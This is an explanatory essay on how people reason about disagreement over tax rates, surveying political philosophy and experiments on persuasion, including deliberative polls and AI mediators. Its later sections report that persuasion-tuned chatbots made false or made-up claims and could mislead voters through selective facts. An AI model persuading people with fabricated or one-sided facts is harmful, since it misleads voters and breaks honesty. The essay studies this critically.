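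The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron went further in *Law and Disagreement* (1999). He argued that the burdens of judgement apply to justice as much as to religion, so people will disagree about rights and fair shares as well as about how to live. Yet they often need a common decision. The country can't have a top tax rate of 40 percent for Martin and 45 percent for Ruth. Waldron defended majority voting because it lets people act together without pretending to agree, and gives each person's view the most weight it can have if all views count equally.

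He also thought that moral realism makes little difference here. Even if a correct weight exists, Ruth and Martin have no agreed way to find out which of them has it. Handing the decision to judges or economists wouldn't help, because they disagree about justice too.

But people also disagree about majority rule. Some would give experts more say, and others would let courts overrule parliament. The philosopher Thomas Christiano argued that this threatens Waldron's case. If disagreement about the tax means that Ruth may not simply impose her view, disagreement about majority rule seems to mean that Waldron may not impose his. If he answers that majority rule is fair whatever its opponents think, he is relying on a disputed value judgement, and Ruth can ask why she may not do the same about poor children.

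Waldron can reply that a country needs some way of making decisions, including decisions about how to decide, and that equal votes favour nobody's opinion in advance. This is a good reason to prefer voting to rule by whoever feels most certain. But it depends on the moral claim that treating people as equals matters, so the case for voting still involves moral argument.

Giving people equal votes also doesn't guarantee that the result will treat them as equals. A majority could vote to take everything that top earners own. Dworkin thought that courts may sometimes protect people from such decisions without making a country less democratic. Waldron answered that judges also disagree about what rights people have, and settle the matter by a majority vote among themselves. This is a fair point about who should decide, but a minority still has no assurance about what the majority will do. The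 danger is much smaller when the vote is on raising a tax rate by five points. If Ruth loses that vote, she has good reason to obey the law, and she can still say that the majority was wrong.

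## What happens when people argue about policy

Before the vote on the top tax rate, Ruth and Martin can each try to change the other's mind. Researchers have run experiments on what happens when people like them learn new facts, study an argument or talk to opponents. Someone who switches sides may have revised a forecast or a value, or may just have given the answer the researchers seemed to want. In some experiments, the researchers can't tell which of these happened.

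### Facts about inequality and taxes

In *How Elastic Are Preferences for Redistribution?*, Kuziemko, Norton and colleagues (2015) tested whether learning about inequality makes Americans want to tax the rich more. In 2011 and 2012 they recruited about 4,000 people through Amazon's online marketplace for small jobs and showed facts about inequality and taxes to about half of them, chosen at random. They could look up their place in the income distribution and see what they would have earned if inequality had stayed at its 1980 level. They saw a chart in which the economy grew faster in periods with high top tax rates. They also learned that only the largest 0.1 percent of estates pay the estate tax, a tax on what people leave when they die.

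The information raised the share of people who called inequality a very serious problem from 29 to 39 percent, but it hardly changed views on income tax. The average tax rate people wanted for the richest 1 percent rose from about 30 to 31 percent, a small change compared with the ten-point gap between liberals and conservatives. But support for raising the estate tax rose from 17 to 53 percent.

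Most people had been badly wrong about who pays the estate tax. Kuziemko and colleagues ran another experiment with about 1,800 new people. Some saw only the facts about the estate tax, while others also saw a picture of a mansion and a remark that the tax can help "level the playing field".

| What people saw | Knew how few estates pay | Wanted to raise the tax |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12% | 21% |
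| The facts alone | 50% | 32% |
| The facts, the mansion and the remark | 44% | 50% |

The plain version taught the fact to slightly more people but changed far fewer opinions, so most of the larger shift came from something other than learning who pays. Some of it may have come from the remark about a level playing field, which is a reason some people may not have thought of before. But the experiment can't separate the effect of that remark from the effect of the mansion, which isn't a reason.

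A month after one round of the original experiment, Kuziemko and colleagues invited 1,039 participants back, and 145 responded. The information had at first raised support for a higher estate tax by 34 points in this group, and 20 points of that increase remained. This is encouraging, but the people who came back may have been the most interested.

Distrust of government may explain why greater concern about inequality did so little to raise support for higher income taxes. The information lowered the share of people who trusted the government from about 16 to 13 percent. In another experiment, Kuziemko and colleagues lowered people's trust by asking them about lobbyists and the Wall Street bailout, and support for most programmes for the poor fell. The same information can therefore change a person's values and forecasts in ways that have opposite effects on their vote. Martin might come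 to give more weight to each dollar the families receive but expect fewer dollars to reach them, and still vote no.

The chart of growth and tax rates was a poor reason for people to change their minds, because much besides taxes changed between the periods it showed. Kuziemko and colleagues admit that they chose simple material they expected to be persuasive, because they wanted to know whether anything could change people's views.

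### Short lessons in economics

In *Understanding Tax Policy* (2021), Stantcheva showed representative samples of Americans short videos explaining how taxes work, much like part of an introductory economics class, while a control group watched none. The video on redistribution covered how unequal American incomes are, how taxes can reduce the gap, and the argument that a dollar generally matters less to a rich person than to a poor one. The video on efficiency covered ways in which high taxes may shrink the economy, such as people turning down a second job, hiding income or moving to another state. A third group saw both, followed by an animation of scales with the benefits on one side and the costs on the other. None of the videos recommended higher or lower taxes, and even the longest took under four and a half minutes.

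People who saw the efficiency video were more likely to think that taxing high incomes hurts the economy, but the video had no detectable effect on their support for progressive income taxes, which take a larger share from people with higher incomes. The redistribution video raised that support by 23 percent of the gap between Democrats and Republicans, and seeing both videos raised it by 18 percent of the gap. Similar videos about the estate tax raised support by about 30 percent of the gap, and with minor exceptions the effects were much the same for both parties.

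These results fit the surveys in which values predicted policy views better than forecasts did, but the efficiency video was a weak test because it listed possible costs without estimating their size. Ruth might have watched it, lowered her forecast from 80 cents to 75, and reasonably kept supporting the tax, since she needs only 67.

The redistribution video combined facts about incomes with an argument about how much a dollar is worth to different people, so we can't tell which changed people's minds. People also watched the videos and gave their views in the same survey, and may have changed their minds back a week later.

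### A class on eating meat

In *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2023) used students' lunch purchases, rather than just survey answers, to test whether philosophical argument affects what people do. In autumn 2019, 730 students at a Californian university read an article by the philosopher James Rachels and discussed it in class for 50 minutes. Rachels argues that enjoying the taste of meat doesn't justify the enormous suffering of animals in factory farms. About half of the students also watched an eleven-minute film with footage from such farms.

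Before the class, 37 percent agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, and a few days afterwards 54 percent did. Seeing the film made no detectable difference to this change. Schwitzgebel and colleagues also obtained campus food receipts for 113 of the students. The share of their purchases that contained meat fell from 30 to 23 percent, while it stayed at about 30 percent for 226 students who hadn't taken the classes. Students who had seen the film cut back the most, from 30 to 21 percent. Those who had only read and talked went from 30 to 25 percent, a drop that was barely statistically significant.

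An earlier experiment by the same researchers had a better comparison group, because half of the students studied charitable giving instead. The figure fell from 28 to 25 percent among those who studied meat and didn't change among the others. In a third study, of 215 economics students in California, some attended a class on how meat affects the climate and health. Meat fell from 58 to 54 percent of their purchases, then gradually returned to about its old level by the end of the academic year.

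The argument probably wasn't the only influence. At the end of each class in the 2019 study, students could anonymously pledge to avoid factory-farmed meat for a day. In one class 5 percent pledged, and in another 79 percent did. One teaching assistant saw a student stand up and announce they would pledge, which seemed to encourage the rest. But peer pressure in class is a less convincing explanation for what students bought for lunch weeks later.

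Many students did not act on their new opinions. Students who agreed after the class that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical still bought meat in 20 percent of their purchases, compared with 26 percent for students who didn't agree. Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust had earlier found that professional ethicists behave no better than other professors on many measures, including giving to charity and returning library books.

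The results may not carry over to taxes. Schwitzgebel and colleagues chose meat partly because most philosophers who write about it agree that people should eat less of it, so any effect would probably go in one direction. Scientific American adds that students' attitudes to meat are variable and unstable. Attitudes to taxes follow party lines, and philosophers disagree about taxation. A good class on taxation might persuade as many students to support Ruth as to support Martin, leaving the average unchanged.

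### A weekend in Dallas

In September 2019, more than 500 registered voters from across the United States spent a long weekend in Dallas discussing immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes the event, called America in One Room. It was a deliberative poll, in which a representative sample answers a survey, reads balanced briefing materials, talks in small moderated groups, questions experts who disagree, and answers the survey again. A control group of 844 people answered the same questions without attending. Participants didn't have to reach an agreement, and they gave their final answers in private.

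Democrats and Republicans were sharply divided on 26 of the survey's 47 proposals. After the weekend, their average positions were closer on 22 of those 26. The table shows average support for five economic proposals on a scale from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour).

| Proposal | Democrats before | Democrats after | Republicans before | Republicans after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly tax on the wealth of the richest | 8.2 | 7.3 | 3.8 | 3.9 |
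| Repeal the estate tax | 3.3 | 3.3 | 5.7 | 5.4 |
| Cut the corporate tax rate from 21 to 15 percent | 2.5 | 1.6 | 5.8 | 3.5 |
| Raise the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour | 8.3 | 6.3 | 3.3 | 2.6 |
| Fund a savings bond for every newborn | 6.8 | 3.5 | 2.7 | 1.4 |

The parties sometimes moved closer without meeting in the middle. Both turned against the corporate tax cut, and the gap narrowed because Republicans turned against it more. Democratic support for the savings bond, which resembles Ruth's child benefit in spending public money on children, fell from 62 to 21 percent. The weekend also moved opinion left on some topics and right on others. Republican support for admitting fewer refugees, for example, fell from 65 to 34 percent.

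Some of these changes seem to reflect new predictions about what the policies would do. Democrats worried about how some proposals would affect the national debt, and about setting one minimum wage for places that differ widely. But according to Stanford News (2021), attitudes also shifted as people learned how a policy would personally affect others in the room. A Republican who met someone with undocumented relatives might have learned something new about deportation, or started to give more weight to harms they already knew about. The survey measured which policies people supported, so we can't tell from it which of these happened.

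People who agree to spend a weekend discussing politics with strangers may be unusually willing to change their minds. Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues report in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (2024) that, before the event, the participants were slightly more liberal than the control group and less likely to be white, married or homeowners. But the two groups gave almost the same answers at that point when asked whether people who strongly disagree with them have good reasons. This is only weak evidence that the participants were not unusually open-minded, because people may not know how open-minded they are.

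The moderators could also have steered the discussions. More than nine in ten participants strongly disagreed that their moderator had sometimes tried to influence the group, but they might not have noticed. Whoever chose the experts and wrote the briefing materials had more influence than any moderator. The organisers had a committee whose members held differing political views check the materials for balance.

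The most serious objection is that the changes didn't last. Fishkin and his co-authors combined the answers on the 26 divisive proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). On the economy, the participants' average rose from 4.3 to 4.8 over the weekend and was back at 4.3 ten months later. On immigration, it fell from 4.3 to 3.2, then rose back to 4.0. Once the researchers allowed for changes in the control group, the long-term effects seemed to disappear. Kuziemko and colleagues report that an earlier weekend in Britain, on crime and prisons, also had no effect after ten months.

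Fishkin and colleagues reply that a deliberative poll is meant to find out what the public would think after hearing the arguments, and that governments can use the answer even if participants later forget what they heard. Whether this is a good reply depends on why people changed back. Their views at the end of the weekend were better informed than their views the following summer if they had forgotten the arguments, but less informed if they had since come across sound objections that the briefing materials left out.

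A year after the event, 60 percent of the participants said they would vote for Joe Biden and 31 percent for Donald Trump, compared with 45 and 41 percent of the control group. Fishkin and colleagues think the weekend made people more engaged in politics, so they followed the campaign and learned more on their own. The participants were more liberal to begin with, which explains part of the difference but probably not all of it, because those with moderate views were more likely to choose Biden than expected from their original opinions and backgrounds. Still, it would be surprising if a weekend that left people's views on policy almost unchanged had a large effect on their votes.

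### Agreeing on what the disagreement is about

Discussion can help people decide even when they still favour different policies. Suppose three voters rank three possible top tax rates.

| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Martin | 40% | 45% | 50% |
| Ruth | 45% | 50% | 40% |
| Nadia | 50% | 40% | 45% |

Martin and Nadia prefer 40 over 45, Martin and Ruth prefer 45 over 50, and Ruth and Nadia prefer 50 over 40. Whichever rate they choose, a majority of the three would prefer a different one.

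The problem arises because Nadia ranks the middle rate last. Perhaps she thinks a five-point rise would cause a political fight and pay for nothing useful. Suppose that after a discussion she sees the question as simply how high the rate should be, and ranks 50 first, 45 second and 40 third. Now 45 beats each of the others by two votes to one. The three voters still have different favourites, but they agree that the options lie on a line from low to high, and each likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. Political scientists call such preferences single-peaked.

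In 2013 Christian List, Robert Luskin, James Fishkin and Iain McLean used data from several deliberative polls to check whether this happens. For each poll they calculated the largest share of participants whose rankings fit on one common line, before and after the discussions. The share generally rose, and it rose more on issues that had received little public attention and among participants who seemed to have learned the most. Agreement on which option was best did not generally increase.

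This is close to what clarifying values is supposed to achieve, and a vote can then produce a stable result. But rankings are little evidence of people's reasons. Ruth and Nadia could order the three rates along the same line while one thinks about child poverty and the other about the national debt. Briefing materials that list the options from lowest to highest might also encourage people to think of them in that order.

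### An AI mediator

Deliberative polls are expensive, so researchers have tried using AI to do some of the work. In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind described a system called the Habermas Machine, after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Members of a small group each write down their opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model drafts several statements intended to represent the whole group's views. The system predicts how each member would rank them and presents the one with the best predicted rankings overall. The members then criticize that statement in writing, and the model revises it.

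More than 5,000 people in Britain took part in the experiments. They preferred the AI's statement to one by a human mediator about 56 percent of the time, though the mediators were other participants, not professionals. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points on average. The revised statements took account of criticism from people in the minority, so they reflected more than the majority's view.

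The developers trained the system to write statements that people would endorse, and vague statements are easier to endorse than precise ones. Ruth and Martin might both approve of "taxes should be fair and should support families without discouraging work" while each takes it as support for their own side, in which case they would agree only on the wording. The rise in agreement on the original questions is better evidence that some people changed their positions. But the system didn't check facts, so a group could have converged on a statement that relied on a false forecast.

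### Persuasion and accuracy

Other researchers have told AI models to take a side. In December 2025 Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues reported experiments in which nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with one of 19 models. The researchers tested 707 issues and measured how far people agreed with a position on a 100-point scale. The most persuasive combination of training and instructions moved people by about 16 points on average, and by about 26 points if they had opposed the position at first. A month after one of the experiments, roughly two-fifths of the effect remained.

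Telling the model to give people as much information as possible worked better than any other instruction, including telling it to appeal to the listener's own moral values. This suggests that the conversations mainly changed what people believed about the facts, although the researchers measured only people's positions.

Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 470,000 of the models' claims checked and found that about 19 percent were more inaccurate than accurate. In the most persuasive setup, the figure was nearly 30 percent. In general, the methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. David Rand, one of the researchers, suggested that a model pushed to produce more and more facts eventually runs out of true ones and starts making facts up.

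In the same week, Hause Lin, Rand and others published a similar study of elections. Before the 2024 election, about 2,300 Americans talked to a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters about 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards Trump. The effects on opposition voters in Canada and Poland were around 10 points. The chatbot became much less persuasive when the researchers stopped it from using facts. In all three countries, the chatbots supporting right-wing candidates made more false claims than those supporting left-wing ones.

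A person can reason correctly from bad evidence. Suppose a chatbot tells Martin that a study found 95 cents of each dollar would reach families. He needs at least 91 cents to support the tax, so he switches to yes. His weight of 1.1 hasn't changed, and his conclusion follows from what he was told. But if the chatbot invented the study, he has no good reason to switch, even if the tax happens to be a good idea.

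True claims can mislead Martin too. A chatbot could give him ten accurate findings about how child benefits help families and leave out every finding about how taxes affect work. Checking the claims wouldn't reveal the omission. He would need to hear from someone trying just as hard to persuade him of the opposite, which is roughly what the panels of experts in Dallas were for.

The models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier, and much stronger ones have since replaced them. Newer models may be more accurate, but a model with more facts to draw on can also be better at selecting which ones to present.

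### What a change of mind can prove

In the American election experiment, one chatbot moved people towards Harris and another moved people towards Trump. If either candidate was better, one of the chatbots moved people towards the worse one. So the number of people an argument persuades can't by itself show that the argument is sound. Similarly, participants from both parties in the Dallas discussions became less keen on savings bonds for newborns. They may have been right, but to find out we would have to look at what they heard about the cost and the benefits.

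A sound argument can also fail to change anyone's vote. Martin could accept proof that 75 cents will reach families and still vote no. An experimenter who recorded only his vote would conclude that the evidence had no effect on him.

Others may refuse to change their minds when they should. After reading Rachels and discussing the article for most of an hour, nearly half of the students still did not agree that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical. Some may have found a real flaw in the argument, and others may just have liked eating meat. Telling them apart would require asking for their objections and judging whether those objections were good.
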